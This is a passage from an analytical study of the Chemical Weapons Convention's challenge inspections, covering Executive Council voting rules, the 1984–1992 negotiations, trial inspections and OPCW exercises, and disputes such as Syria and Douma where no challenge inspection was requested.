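FDD (2021) counted 27 OPCW member states that tended to vote with Russia and 38 that often abstained. It urged Washington to win over the abstainers because abstentions made two-thirds majorities harder to reach. FDD is an advocacy group, and the categories are its own. If the Council had the same proportions as the full membership, about six of its members would side with Russia and eight would often abstain. Those 14 would be just enough to defeat a proposal that needs 28 votes. But in a vote to stop a challenge inspection requested by a Western government, the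 eight abstentions would help the inspection go ahead, and the six members siding with Russia would be 25 votes short of the 31 needed to stop it.

Under bloc voting, the red-light filter therefore protects inspections well but does little to prevent abuse. A state with nine to eleven dependable allies on the Council can get its inspection even if the request is plainly frivolous or abusive, because those allies only have to abstain. The Council is likely to stop a request only when the requesting state's own allies find it indefensible.

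## How negotiators arrived at the red-light filter, 1984 to 1992

The Council's power to stop a challenge inspection is weak because it was a compromise between governments that didn't want the Council to have that power at all and governments that wanted no inspection to start without its approval. They negotiated in the Conference on Disarmament, a forum in Geneva that works by consensus. The three-quarters rule was part of the proposal that the chairman of its chemical weapons talks put forward in June 1992.

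The surviving record is mostly draft treaties, speeches and summaries. Governments wrote most of these to persuade each other, so they are good evidence of what each government demanded but weaker evidence of why.

### The American draft of 1984

In the 1970s Western governments insisted on mandatory inspections, while the Soviet Union and its allies wanted each state to rely mainly on its own satellites and intelligence. According to *The Projected Chemical Weapons Convention* (Bernauer 1990), a guide to the talks from the UN's disarmament research institute, the two superpowers agreed in 1979 that one state could request an inspection in another, but the Soviet side held that the state receiving the request could refuse. In 1982 the Soviet Union agreed to regular inspections of the destruction of declared stockpiles, but it still did not offer mandatory inspections for suspected violations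 elsewhere.

Regular visits to declared sites would not cover hidden weapons and factories. The United Kingdom's *Verification and Compliance* (1984), document CD/431 of 10 February, argued that the treaty therefore needed challenge inspections as well. Western governments added that a reconnaissance satellite could not distinguish a nerve agent plant from an ordinary chemical plant. Few countries had such satellites anyway.

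On 18 April 1984 the United States presented a complete draft treaty, CD/500. Its Article X let a state request an inspection of another state's government and military sites at 48 hours' notice, and the other state could not refuse. Western governments came to call this approach "anytime, anywhere, without the right of refusal".

The American draft was narrower than the slogan because it put private property under a separate article that let a state refuse inspection. The Americans did this because the Fourth Amendment to the US Constitution forbids unreasonable searches. The Soviet Union, where the state owned the factories, objected that this would expose Soviet industry and shelter American companies. In April 1986 the United States extended the draft's mandatory inspections to private sites that supplied the government. Soviet delegates still wanted them to cover every private plant,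 including those that American corporations owned abroad.

The American draft also contained a filter: a mandatory inspection could start only if a Fact-Finding Panel of five states agreed to it. The panel would consist of the United States, the Soviet Union, another Western state, another socialist state and one neutral or non-aligned state. The United States had already included such a panel in its outline of February 1983, document CD/343.

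This was a green-light filter, and delegations from every political group disliked it. They said the panel would decide on political grounds and that every party should have the right to start an inspection. They also expected the neutral member to hold the deciding vote in many cases, since each bloc had two seats. A small non-aligned country might have had to choose between Washington and Moscow whenever one accused the other. Bernauer reports that the chief American delegate conceded in September 1989 that the panel had little support, although the United States still formally backed it.

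### British alternatives and the origins of managed access

The Soviet Union refused to negotiate on the American terms, and Soviet commentators called the draft a ploy to prevent progress. Britain proposed a compromise in document CD/715 of 15 July 1986, which the minister responsible, Tim Renton, explained to Parliament nine days later (Hansard, 1986). Any state could demand a challenge inspection, and the accused state would have ten days to demonstrate its compliance, normally by letting in an international team. In exceptional circumstances it could refuse direct inspection, but it would then have to demonstrate compliance by other means.

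Those other means might include partial access, photographs, observation from outside, or samples from the surrounding area. Negotiators had to decide what would happen if the accused state offered an alternative that the requesting state thought inadequate. By 1989, according to Bernauer, delegations had three answers to this "last word" problem. Most Western and socialist governments wanted full access unless the requesting state accepted the alternative. China and India seemed to favour leaving the decision to the inspectors, while Pakistan and some other non-aligned states wanted to refer the dispute to the Council. Supporters of the first two answers feared that the Council would delay, or that its members would vote according to their political interests.

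The United States did not support the British option of refusing direct inspection and instead proposed managed access, which would at least let inspectors into the site. British officials then worked out much of the detail, partly through trial inspections at their own military sites. Graham Cooper, a technical adviser to the British delegation, describes their method in *Inspections on Request* (Cooper, 1990). The hosts should decide in advance the smallest part of a missile, aircraft or room that they have to hide. They can then make a restrictive first offer and relax it step by step to that limit.

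Cooper argued for cooperation largely because it served the host's own interests. Inspectors who get convincing answers leave sooner and so learn less about a site's secrets. In the early trials, inspectors who had to fight for access to a building became more suspicious when it turned out to be empty. The British therefore began letting them choose which rooms or bunkers to enter, up to an agreed share of the total. The hosts couldn't predict which ones the inspectors would choose, but the limit kept the inspectors from building up a full picture of the site.

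Under the 1984 draft, a government worried about espionage had good reason to want a body that could stop inspectors from coming. Managed access weakened that reason, because a government that could protect its secrets during an inspection had less need to block it. By 1990 a British minister could tell the Conference that Britain could grant access to any of its sites for a challenge inspection. This was a serious test of the idea because Britain had nuclear weapons to protect, though other governments might have had less confidence in their ability to manage a visit.

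### The Soviet Union says yes

At first the Soviet Union accepted mandatory inspections only for reported attacks and for sites that a state had declared. In the summer of 1987 its ambassador, Yuri Nazarkin, was still complaining that the American position on challenge inspections was unclear, according to a Conference on Disarmament record. Four meetings later, on 6 August, the Soviet foreign minister, Eduard Shevardnadze, addressed the delegates in Geneva. Bernauer cites the record of that meeting, published in French as *Compte rendu définitif de la quatre cent vingt-huitième séance* (1987, CD/PV.428), and the record of the next meeting as sources for the Soviet Union's acceptance of inspections at all sites without a right of refusal.

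The Soviet Union had now gone further than the British compromise. Relations with the West were improving, and Moscow was also accepting inspections in other arms control agreements. It still worried about abuse and proposed that a state making a frivolous request should compensate the inspected state. Other delegations suggested charging the requesting state for an inspection that found nothing, or suspending an abuser's rights under the treaty. Many observers thought fear of an equally abusive request in return would deter abuse more than any of these penalties.

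Soviet opposition had also meant that many other states did not need to reveal their own views, Bernauer explains. After 1987 it became clear that China was reluctant too, as were Argentina, Brazil, India and Yugoslavia, all leading members of the non-aligned Group of 21. They did not explain their reasons in detail, but Bernauer suggests that they may have been thinking of their industries, their armed forces or a hostile neighbour.

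Several non-aligned governments wanted the Council to decide whether a state had broken the treaty, so that the accuser would not also be the judge. India proposed a Council of six Western, six socialist and twelve neutral or non-aligned members, deciding by a two-thirds majority. A decision would have needed sixteen votes, so any nine members could have blocked it. The non-aligned group could have done so alone, but neither the Western nor the socialist group had enough votes.

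Most Western and socialist governments thought the requesting state should judge for itself whether the other state had complied. The United States went further and opposed any Council or Conference vote on compliance. If such a vote cleared a suspected state, a government with secret evidence against that state would find it harder to justify suspending or leaving the treaty. The same governments also had reason to resist a Council vote before an inspection, because a majority that might wrongly clear a suspected state might also block the inspection.

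### China's demand and America's second thoughts

In April 1990 the Swedish ambassador Carl-Magnus Hyltenius, who chaired the negotiations that year, proposed a complete text for Article IX. It gave states a choice of steps, from private talks to a mandatory inspection, and put the Organisation's staff in charge of any inspection. Johan Molander, the deputy head of the Swedish delegation, wrote in an article published alongside Cooper's that the non-aligned states then proved more willing to open their sites than he had expected. They wanted the Secretariat to run the inspection without direction from the requesting state's observer, and the Council to assess the results.

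China then asked for much more, proposing to limit inspections to sites "relevant" to the treaty and to have the Organisation examine each request and decide whether to launch an inspection. Molander assumed that this task would fall to the Council. The proposal was another green-light filter, run by a larger body than the American panel.

Molander objected that the Council would take too long, giving a guilty state time to clear the site. Its members would also have no independent information for judging whether a site was relevant, so they would fall back on politics, and an unpopular or weak state would have a poor chance of getting a request approved. Council approval might protect a small country from a powerful state that used accusations to bully it, but it could also prevent the small country from making a justified accusation against a state with many friends.

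According to Molander, no other government supported the substance of China's proposal. He was hardly neutral, since his own country had written the text that China was resisting, but the objections don't depend on his neutrality. Document CD/CW/WP.316 of 6 August 1990 recorded the proposed changes to Hyltenius's text and left the dispute unresolved.

Meanwhile, the United States had stopped defending the challenge inspections it had proposed in 1984. Molander thought it was now "not taking yes for an answer". Throughout the 1990 session, its delegates said that Washington was reviewing its policy and considering challenge inspections together with similar arrangements in other arms control agreements. Western delegations worried that the review would end in a right to refuse inspections. Many read the British minister's offer to open every site as a message to Washington.

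A plausible explanation for the retreat is that Soviet acceptance meant the proposed inspections might actually happen. While Moscow refused, the American government could demand access to every Soviet base without planning for Soviet inspectors at its own. The evidence for the timing of the retreat is much stronger than the evidence for this motive.

On 15 July 1991 the United States presented a new text, document CD/CW/WP.352, with Britain, Japan and Australia as co-sponsors. According to Hansard (1991), a member of the British Parliament asked whether the government still supported challenge inspections at any time and place without a right of refusal. The minister, Douglas Hogg, replied that "intrusive challenge inspections" would be essential, but did not repeat the three conditions. He also said Britain had consulted the rest of the Western group before the four governments presented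 the text. His wording suggests the sponsors had moved away from the 1984 position, though it doesn't show how far.

### The chairman's compromise of 1992

In 1992, delegations asked the chairman to record the results of the negotiations in a single draft. He supplied his own solutions where they had not agreed, including on some details of challenge inspections. He explained his reasons in the Conference on Disarmament's *Explanatory Note* (1992), which he issued on 26 June as document CD/CW/WP.414.

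The chairman described three positions on the Council's role but did not name the governments that held them. Some delegations wanted the Secretariat to carry out every request without question, with no role for the Council before the inspection. One group wanted to require the Council to approve each inspection by a two-thirds majority. Others would let the Council stop an inspection, but only by consensus.

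The draft gave the Council 40 seats. The table shows how many members it would have taken to stop an inspection under each rule, assuming all 40 could vote and the two-thirds majority meant two-thirds of all members.

| Rule | Members needed to stop an inspection |
|---|---|
| No Council vote beforehand | No number would be enough |
| Consensus to stop it | 40 |
| Three-quarters to stop it (the chairman's draft) | 30 |
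| Two-thirds to approve it | 14, by withholding support |

The red-light filter had thus already been proposed in its most extreme form, a consensus rule under which a single Council member friendly to the requesting state could have saved any inspection. The chairman kept the presumption that the inspection would go ahead but lowered the number of votes needed to stop it from 40 to 30. Those who wanted the Council to approve each request got much less than half of what they had asked for. When a forty-first seat was later added, the number of votes needed to stop an inspection rose to 31.

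According to the chairman, the high majority required for a veto and the short list of grounds for one protected a state's right to request an inspection. He called the vote itself an effective protection for the inspected state against improper requests. That seems optimistic given the number of votes a veto needs, at least where the requesting state has a dozen loyal allies on the Council.

The timing of the vote helped to reconcile the two sides. Inspection preparations would begin without waiting for the Council's decision, which removed one of the main objections to involving it. Governments that feared abuse got a collective decision before any inspector arrived, which the other side had opposed.

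Other parts of the draft also protected them, and this protection was probably worth more to them than the vote. Delegations had disagreed about how long a state should have to prepare a site. Some would allow only a few hours, others 72 or 144, and one proposal was for six months. The chairman settled on up to 120 hours for difficult cases. One position on access would have let a state offer only an overflight in exceptional cases, but the draft required it to admit at least individual inspectors, under managed access. States could withhold agreement to a foreign observer, although the chairman expected most to give it.

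The chairman gave the Council the task of reviewing the final report and proposing further measures if necessary. He avoided requiring a formal decision on the result because people might misuse it as a public verdict. This left room for the disagreement Trapp describes over who rules on compliance.

All these provisions were part of a larger bargain. The same draft also allowed Russia to seek more time to destroy its chemical weapons, so a government could have accepted a filter it disliked in return for something unrelated. The chairman wrote his explanation to win support for the whole package, and he does not say in it who first suggested three-quarters or why he preferred it to two-thirds or four-fifths.

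The chairman explained the late disclosure of the site more clearly. By 1989 delegations were discussing whether a requesting state could name only the country at first and reveal the location when the inspectors landed. The 1992 draft moved the disclosure to twelve hours before their arrival. The chairman wrote that this would keep the inspected state's preparation time short and help to deter violations. The secrecy was therefore deliberate, but he did not mention that the Council's twelve hours could run out before the site was named. The drafters may have accepted that consequence or overlooked it.

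The negotiators also considered limiting how many inspections a state could request or receive. Supporters of quotas wanted to protect states and the Secretariat from too many requests. Opponents feared that a fixed allowance would make an exceptional measure routine. The Conference on Disarmament draft contained no quotas, but it allowed the Director-General to ask the Council for help if requests became too numerous.

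The Conference concluded the text on 3 September 1992, and the treaty opened for signature in Paris on 13 January 1993, according to the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence's *U.S. Capability to Monitor Compliance with the Chemical Weapons Convention* (1994). Robert Mathews, an Australian defence scientist who contributed a chapter to Thakur and Haru, recalls that some people in 1992 expected at least three or four requests a year once the treaty was working. They overestimated how often governments would use the procedure. The drafters' fears of abuse and their hopes that the Council would stop it were also predictions about how governments would behave, and no request has yet tested them.

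## What trial inspections and exercises have shown

Governments began rehearsing challenge inspections before the treaty was finished, and the OPCW later ran its own exercises. These trials are the closest thing to experiments on the procedure. They test travel, staffing and the protection of secrets fairly well, but they haven't tested how the procedure works with an unwilling host, because every host so far has volunteered.

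### National trials

Britain ran a series of trials at its own government sites, mainly to learn how to protect military and intelligence secrets during an inspection. John Walker, a Foreign Office official, presented the lessons at the 2002 workshop in Washington whose proceedings Tucker edited. The main lesson was that the host can offer some form of access to any building, however sensitive. Walker added that the access should have limits and that the host has to prepare the site carefully. But "some form of access" is a low standard, since it could mean one inspector looking in from a doorway.

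Walker's published lessons are a single page of advice. They omit the number of trials, the names of the sites, and how often the inspectors reached the right conclusion. Britain had no chemical weapons programme to hide, so its trials could measure how well inspectors detect one only if the organisers planted evidence of a pretend programme.

Much of the advice concerns how hosts should behave. A host who doesn't know an answer should find it, because a wrong guess damages trust. When hosts helped too much, inspectors began to suspect that they were being led around. In one British trial, the person playing the requesting state's observer had a list of secrets to collect. The hosts confined the observer to a small room, and the observer called a press conference to accuse them of a cover-up.

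Tucker lists seven other countries that had held trials by 2002: Brazil, India, Pakistan, South Africa, Sweden, Switzerland and the United States. Some of these trials included OPCW staff. Brazil and India had been wary of challenge inspections during the negotiations, so their trials suggest they at least took the possibility of receiving one seriously.

These trials exposed some ordinary weaknesses. In Brazil, some of the inspectors spoke Spanish but none spoke Portuguese, and they understood only about three-quarters of what they heard. At a commercial chemical plant, dozens of vehicles left during a change of shift, and the inspectors could check only the tankers and the large trucks carrying drums. At American military sites, the hosts tended to make their opening briefing as uninformative as possible, so even a friendly host with nothing illegal to hide may withhold a good deal of information.

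The teams had only about ten members each, so the trials showed little about moving and organising the much larger team that a big site would need.

### The 2002 workshop

The Washington workshop tried to fill that gap on paper. Of its 28 participants, 15 worked for American government departments, companies or institutes, and the others came from Canada, France, Germany, the Netherlands, South Africa, Switzerland and Britain. Nobody came from Russia, China, India or Iran, so the discussion probably reflects the concerns of states likely to request an inspection better than those of states likely to receive one.

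In the scenario, the United States suspects a fictional country of making nerve agent at the Chamberlain Facility, an undeclared state-owned complex with about 50 structures on 700 acres. A doctor has reported a conversation with an unnamed worker, American intelligence has intercepted a call about missing chemicals, and infrared images show unusual activity at night. Thomas Cataldo, the US defence official who wrote the scenario, left open whether the accusation was true, so the participants could study how an inspection might go wrong but not whether this one would have caught a violator.

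#### Thirty inspectors and ten seats

The Secretariat in the scenario estimates that it needs 30 inspectors, three times as many as in a typical national trial, and they take six tonnes of equipment. The OPCW has about 200 inspectors, and most are available because a budget shortfall has already reduced the number of routine inspections. But its only fund for challenge inspections is an account for analysing samples, so it has to cancel more routine visits to chemical plants to pay for this inspection.

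Flights are a bigger problem. Two airlines fly to the country every day, but each has only ten free seats per flight for the next five days, and no charter or military aircraft are available. Four inspectors leave first, and the other 26 follow the next day on three flights.

The hosts refuse to let the first four inspectors leave the airport until the rest of the team has arrived and officials have examined the equipment. The team reaches the site 33 hours after the first inspectors landed, within the treaty's 36-hour limit. The inspectors may have lost most of a day of watching the gates by travelling separately, but this doesn't delay their entry, because the hosts insist on the full 108 hours the treaty allows. The inspectors enter nearly six days after the request.

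The participants recommended sending a small advance team to watch the gates, with one more person than there are gates. Chamberlain has four gates, so the scenario's advance team of four was one person short. Even a team of the right size would need the host's permission to leave the airport early.

Workshop participants also heard that the OPCW has no aircraft of its own. Officials had discussed buying some and looked into chartering them from the UN's World Food Programme, but both were too expensive. A charter also needs crew visas and clearance from every country along the route. The requesting state or another government could lend an aircraft, but the participants expected this only if there was a consensus that the inspection was a good idea.

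#### A Council meeting without a vote

Cataldo's scenario includes a special session of the Council, where the Director-General and the team leader brief the members. The members lack the votes to stop the inspection, so preparations continue. This outcome was written into the script. Nobody played the 41 delegations or had to explain a vote to a government at home.

The result is plausible, however. The scenario uses the Council's real membership in 2002, with the United States on the Council and the invented country off it. Any ten of the other 40 members could have saved the inspection by not voting to stop it. Nine of the 40 were Western allies or partners of the United States, such as Britain, Canada and Sweden. They needed only one more member to join them, and Japan, South Korea and Poland were all on the Council.

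The participants thought a vote to stop an inspection was "extremely unlikely, albeit not impossible". They also noted that a vote could be hard to arrange because many delegates worked in Brussels rather than The Hague, and it was unclear whether they could travel and get instructions within twelve hours. Travel or communication delays would have helped the Americans by making the inspection harder to stop.

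#### Inside the site

The participants expected each inspector to spend eight hours a day inspecting, eight on reports and support work, and eight resting, so about ten of the 30 would be inspecting at any moment. Three or four groups of two or three, or six to twelve people in total, would also have to watch the gates and important buildings around the clock. If they came from the ten on the inspecting shift, hardly anyone would be left to search 50 structures. Thirty inspectors may therefore be too few for a site of this size, and ten would certainly be too few.

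The hosts send all the workers home, which lets them seal every gate except one and frees inspectors for the search. But it also leaves only the manager to interview, and the inspectors have to wait outside several buildings while someone looks for the keys. The hosts can describe all this as cooperation, and the inspectors would find it hard to prove otherwise.

Sampling causes more trouble. On the last day, the inspectors ask to test drums of what looks like chemical waste. The hosts refuse but offer liquid from the site's waste-treatment plant if the inspectors use "blinding" software, which hides part of the result to protect trade secrets. The test finds none of the most tightly controlled chemicals on the treaty's lists.

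The OPCW itself required blinding software in 2002, and the participants thought it made the analysis much less useful. At the strictest of its five levels, the chemist saw only a yes or a no, and could not tell a full match from a partial one or even be sure that the machine was working. Switching to a less strict level in practice meant bringing a second machine. The participants suggested running an ordinary analysis with the hosts watching.

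The fictional team also asked for the drums too late. Tucker records that inspectors should take samples at least 48 hours before an inspection ends to get results before they leave. In an 84-hour inspection, that leaves them 36 hours to decide what to test. A team that starts with the least intrusive methods, as the treaty calls for, could easily miss that deadline.

Some of the weaknesses came from the OPCW's staffing. It had few interpreters who knew technical vocabulary, and adding outside linguists to a team required a lengthy approval process. It recruited no specialists in examining computers, which would probably be a more serious gap today than in 2002. The OPCW did not allow digital cameras in 2002 because the images were too easy to alter, but by 2016 it was listing them among its new equipment.

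By the end of the inspection, the team has had some access to every structure and found no listed chemicals, but it still has questions about the laboratory and the drums. The participants considered this a realistic result. They advised the requesting state to explain from the start that it wanted to clarify a suspicion, and warned against treating a failure to find proof as a finding of innocence. That is reasonable advice, but it also means that a government could suffer politically for making an accusation and learn little that it didn't already suspect.

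### The OPCW's own exercises

The OPCW practises with its own inspectors, and its larger field exercises involve closer to the number of inspectors a real inspection would need. Thailand's Ministry of Foreign Affairs announced that 25 inspectors would take part in the sixth challenge inspection exercise, at a Thai chemical plant in 2011. Brazil, Britain, Germany and the Netherlands had hosted the earlier ones. The OPCW (2007) described a Dutch exercise as part of its work to stay ready. In Tunisia in 2010, according to the OPCW, staff practised investigating alleged chemical weapons use and delivering aid to victims.

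| Date | Place | Scenario | Role of the host state |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2007 | Netherlands | Challenge inspection | Accused |
| October 2010 | Tunisia | Alleged chemical attack and delivery of aid | Asks for help |
| October–November 2011 | Thailand | Challenge inspection of a chemical plant | Accused |
| February 2015 | Rieti, Italy | Challenge inspection from request to finish | Accused |
| July 2017 | United Kingdom | Secret laboratory and munitions site | Asks for help |
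| December 2017 | Romania | Chemical incident with casualties | Asks for help |
| February 2018 | Serbia | Chemical attack by a non-state group | Asks for help |

The OPCW has given conflicting accounts of an exercise in Italy. In June 2016 it reported that 16 inspectors had practised every phase of a challenge inspection at Rieti in February 2015, with British evaluators. But a year earlier, it had told the Council that it held no such field exercise between May 2014 and May 2015, because the work in Syria needed too many people. The earlier report does mention introductory training in Italy for 16 new recruits, so the two reports probably describe the same event. If so, the fullest rehearsal in these reports was part of the introductory training for new recruits.

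In 2017 and 2018, the field exercises mostly rehearsed missions that a host had invited. In the British exercise, the inspectors dealt with a secret laboratory, a place for filling munitions and a test area, all of which a challenge inspection might look for. Because the host government had invited them, they could practise taking samples and working in protective suits, but not resolving disputes over the perimeter or access to a locked room. The main practice the OPCW reported specifically for challenge inspections in that period was a two-day refresher course and table-top exercise at its headquarters in July 2017.

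The choice makes sense because governments had been requesting invited missions, but it means inspectors get the least practice in the most contentious parts of a challenge inspection. The OPCW has since taken steps to address this. It reports that 16 people attended a workshop on challenge inspections and investigations of alleged use in December 2024, and that 18 inspectors took a British-sponsored course in difficult negotiations in April 2025.

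The published results contain little detail. The OPCW reported that the lessons from Rieti were useful for its fact-finding missions in 2015, and that the exercises in Romania and Serbia produced a list of improvements for future training. The reports for 2015, 2016, 2018 and 2025 don't show whether any team met the treaty's deadlines or found what the organisers had hidden. An organisation that wants to deter violators has good reason not to publish its failures, so the lack of reported failures is weak evidence of success.

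### Could the OPCW send a large team now?

In some ways the Secretariat is much better prepared than it was in 2002. It has years of experience from dangerous missions in Syria and elsewhere, and a laboratory it can take to a site. Its Situation Centre supports teams in the field around the clock. By July 2025 the OPCW had created an Office of Special Missions to run all its non-routine operations.

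Keeping experienced inspectors is harder. They can normally serve for no more than seven years, and in 2018 the OPCW reported that 52% of them had served for less than two. In November 2024 the Conference allowed the Director-General to rehire former inspectors, and the OPCW says this has brought a noticeable improvement. The Secretariat has also moved towards smaller teams, which take fewer people away from routine work. Smaller teams would ease the shortage of airline seats, but they would make a site like Chamberlain even harder to search.

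The arrangements that depend on member states have improved slowly or not at all. Between May 2015 and May 2025, the number of states that had designated a point of entry rose from 108 to 142. The number that gave inspectors two-year visas, had promised to do so, or required no visa rose from 134 to 144. But the number that had arranged radio frequencies for inspectors, or a quick way to get them, fell from 94 to 86. Without a frequency, a team might not be able to use its hand-held radios.

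Visas are probably the most serious of these problems. The OPCW reported in 2015 that obtaining one took about a week on average, though embassies could sometimes issue one faster. An application would also warn the accused state that inspectors were coming. A government with something to hide therefore has a reason to leave its visa arrangements unfinished. The lack of a designated point of entry matters less, because the Secretariat expects to choose one itself.

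Deutsch (2026), in *US arrears leave chemical weapons watchdog facing budget crisis*, reported for Reuters on 23 November 2026 that the OPCW was missing a quarter of its €83 million annual budget, largely because the United States had not paid its full contribution. The Director-General, Sabrina Dallafior, planned to pause operations in December, and the destruction of banned munitions in Syria might have to stop. Sputnik's *禁止化学武器组织总干事：财务陷入困境 可能自12月1日起暂停部分工作* (2026) reported that the pause would start on 1 December unless the overdue money arrived, and that the Secretariat would use the pause to review its plans for 2027. A month earlier, Koblentz (2026) had warned in *Chemical Security Is National Security* that a halt in American funding was endangering work to find and destroy chemical weapons.

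The OPCW must still carry out a challenge inspection when its planned work is paused, and the direct cost is probably manageable. If 30 inspectors each needed a €2,000 return flight and €300 a day for ten days, the total would be €150,000, before freight and laboratory work. Even five times that amount would be less than 1% of the annual budget. The 2002 participants thought that the members would have to find the money, or that the OPCW should set up a reserve.

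A short pause could make a team easier to assemble, because inspectors who would otherwise be travelling would be in The Hague, as in the 2002 scenario. A long shortage would be more damaging, because the OPCW could lose experienced staff and the exercises that train their replacements, both of which it would still need to assemble a large team at short notice.

It would also leave the OPCW more dependent on governments for aircraft when commercial flights are full or a war has stopped them. A government that abstained in the Council has no obligation to lend a plane. The team might have to fly on an aircraft from the requesting state or one of its close allies, which would make it easier for the accused government to portray the inspectors as agents of its accuser.

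## Disputes in which no state requested a challenge inspection, 1997 to 2026

Governments have accused one another of breaking the Chemical Weapons Convention many times since 1997. No request for a challenge inspection in any of these disputes appears in news or official reports up to 30 November 2026. A secret request is very unlikely, because a request reaches 41 governments at once and the final report goes to all 193 states parties. Nobody outside the governments concerned can rule out a private threat to request an inspection, because it would leave no public trace.

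In some cases there was no state party to challenge. The OPCW's *Opening Statement by the Director-General to the Thirtieth Session* (2025) lists documented uses of chemical weapons in Iraq, Malaysia, Syria and the United Kingdom. The attacker in Iraq was Islamic State, an armed group. In Malaysia, two women smeared the nerve agent VX on the half-brother of North Korea's leader at an airport in 2017. North Korea, which is widely suspected of ordering the killing, has never joined the treaty.

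### Iran and Cuba

The United States suspected Iran of making chemical weapons before the treaty took effect, and has made similar accusations since. Iran acknowledged in 1998 that it had built a chemical weapons capability late in its war with Iraq, but said it had ended the programme. In November 2018 Kenneth Ward, the American envoy to the OPCW, said that Iran had never declared the chemical weapons it sent to Libya in the 1980s or its equipment for filling munitions, and that it was working on drugs that act on the nervous system, for use as weapons. Iran denied breaking the treaty.

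Some of the evidence came from Libya, where the authorities that replaced Muammar Gaddafi in 2011 found mustard-gas munitions that the United States believed were Iranian. An inspection in Iran could have revealed little about a delivery made thirty years earlier. The alleged drug research was a better target for inspection because it needs laboratories and test equipment, but hospitals use similar drugs as anaesthetics, so Iran could often have offered an innocent explanation.

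In December 2020 the United States imposed sanctions on the Shahid Meysami Group in Karaj, a suspected centre of this research. It could have asked the OPCW to inspect the site, but chose not to. The OPCW's *Opening Statement by the Director-General to the 109th Session* (2025) mentions reported attacks on the group's site on 15 and 16 June 2025, during the war between Israel and Iran. Iran then called a meeting of the Council. Fernando Arias, the Director-General at the time, explained that Iran had not declared the site, so the Secretariat had no mandate to check it. The Secretariat had asked Iran about the damage and was still waiting for an answer on 8 July.

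Challenge inspections are meant for undeclared sites of this kind. Israel has not ratified the treaty, so it could not have requested one, but any of the 193 states parties could have.

Cuba's best-known accusation against the United States fell under a different treaty, the Biological Weapons Convention. In 1997 Cuba alleged that an American crop-spraying plane had released *Thrips palmi*, an insect that destroys crops, over the island in October 1996. The United States replied that the pilot had only released smoke to signal to another aircraft. The Biological Weapons Convention has no inspectors, so its members met in Geneva in August 1997, and the British diplomat who chaired the meeting reported that they could not reach a firm conclusion. The Chemical Weapons Convention would not have helped Cuba, because the Council could have stopped a request about insects as clearly outside the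 treaty's scope.

### Syria's special inspection powers

From 2013 the OPCW had stronger powers in Syria than Article IX provides, which makes Syria a poor example of a state that escaped a challenge inspection. On 27 September 2013 the Executive Council adopted a plan for Syria's disarmament, and the UN Security Council made it binding the same day in Resolution 2118. Syria had to give inspectors immediate and unfettered access to any site. If a state party named a site that it believed had been part of the weapons programme, the Secretariat had to inspect it unless the Director-General considered this unwarranted or consultations settled the matter.

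Stopping an inspection in Syria took a decision by one official rather than the votes of 31 governments, but the inspectors did not have to wait up to 108 hours at an airport and a perimeter. The arrangement has outlasted the government it was written for. In May 2026 the Secretariat was still sending the Council the monthly reports required by the 2013 decision, according to the OPCW's *Progress in the Elimination of the Syrian Chemical Weapons Programme* (2026).

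These powers did not uncover the hidden part of the programme. Arias told the Conference in 2025 that the former Syrian authorities had tried "continuously but unsuccessfully" to mislead the Secretariat. They did, however, succeed in hiding weapons. According to the OPCW's *Opening Statement by the Director-General to the Executive Council* (2026), the Secretariat had identified 26 problems with Syria's declarations since 2014 and had resolved only seven by March 2026. More than 100 locations may have been involved in the programme. The right to inspect any location was of limited use because inspectors didn't know which ones to inspect, and a challenge inspection would have had the same weakness.

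The loss of 75 undeclared gas cylinders also shows how easily evidence can disappear, even under a cooperating government. In August 2025 experts from the old programme told the Secretariat that the cylinders were at a military base near Aleppo. The Secretariat asked the new government to keep them there, and both sides postponed a visit because the area was unsafe. When inspectors arrived on 27 January 2026, the cylinders were gone. Syrian officials reported that someone had removed them on 24 December and that a local scrapyard had destroyed them. The five-month delay was, however, far longer than a challenge inspection allows.

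The new government's help has nonetheless produced results. In July 2026, the Council approved plans to destroy some of the newly declared stock north of Damascus, including materials for making a nerve agent, according to Hiru News' *Chemical weapons watchdog reinstates Syria’s voting rights*.

### Fact-finding missions and the attack on Douma

The 2013 powers covered chemical weapons and the places where they were made. To investigate reported attacks, Director-General Ahmet Üzümcü set up a separate Fact-Finding Mission in April 2014 with Syria's agreement. Its inspectors interviewed witnesses, examined medical records and collected samples to establish whether toxic chemicals had been used. They often could not reach the site of a reported attack. In May 2014 attackers hit one of the mission's convoys on its way to a village, and the team later did much of its work outside Syria.

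The mission had no mandate to name the attacker. The Conference voted in June 2018 to give that task to the Secretariat, which formed an Investigation and Identification Team. Syria did not let this team into the country until February 2025, after the Assad government had fallen. Working from abroad, the team still reached conclusions about several attacks, but slowly. In January 2026 it reported reasonable grounds to believe that a Syrian air force helicopter had dropped a gas cylinder on Kafr Zeita on 1 October 2016, injuring 35 people.

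On 7 April 2018 a chlorine attack killed dozens of people in Douma, a rebel-held suburb of Damascus. The United States, Britain and France blamed the Syrian government. Early on 14 April they fired missiles at three sites they linked to its chemical weapons, including a research centre at Barzah in the capital. OPCW inspectors had visited Barzah the previous November and seen no activity that broke the treaty. An OPCW Fact-Finding Mission arrived in Damascus on the day of the strikes, but security problems kept it out of Douma until 21 April. It later found reasonable grounds to believe that someone had used a toxic chemical there, probably chlorine, and in 2023 the OPCW's identification team blamed the Syrian air force.

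Greengarden has argued that a challenge inspection should have come before the airstrikes. The three governments that carried them out were all states parties and had the right to request one. If they were right about the sites, inspectors might have found proof, whereas missiles could destroy the evidence along with the weapons. If Syria had obstructed the inspectors, that would have strengthened the case against it. The argument also bears on whether the strikes were legal, because Britain justified them partly by claiming that there was no practicable alternative to force.

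The timetable weakens the argument. If the three governments had filed a request at 8 a.m. on 8 April, the inspectors had landed two days later, and Syria had used the full 108 hours that the treaty allows for an undeclared site, the inspectors would have entered the site at 8 p.m. on 14 April, about 16 hours after the missiles hit. The governments would have had to delay the strikes for a further day or more to learn the result.

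Syria was also already obliged to admit inspectors to any site, so a challenge inspection at Barzah would have added little to the legal right of access. Existing inspections there had found nothing. A request could have drawn attention to a Syrian refusal, but it would not have protected Syrians from another chlorine attack, the danger Britain cited. Greengarden's case is strongest against bombing the suspected stores and laboratories before anyone had checked the latest intelligence about them. It is weaker as an answer to the attack itself, because searching a laboratory in Damascus would not have revealed who dropped the cylinders on Douma.

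### The poisonings in Salisbury and of Alexei Navalny

On 4 March 2018 someone poisoned Sergei Skripal, a former Russian intelligence officer who had spied for Britain, and his daughter Yulia in the English city of Salisbury. British scientists identified the poison as a Novichok, one of a family of nerve agents that the Soviet Union developed. Britain gave Russia about a day to explain how the poison had got there, and then expelled Russian diplomats, as did more than twenty other countries.

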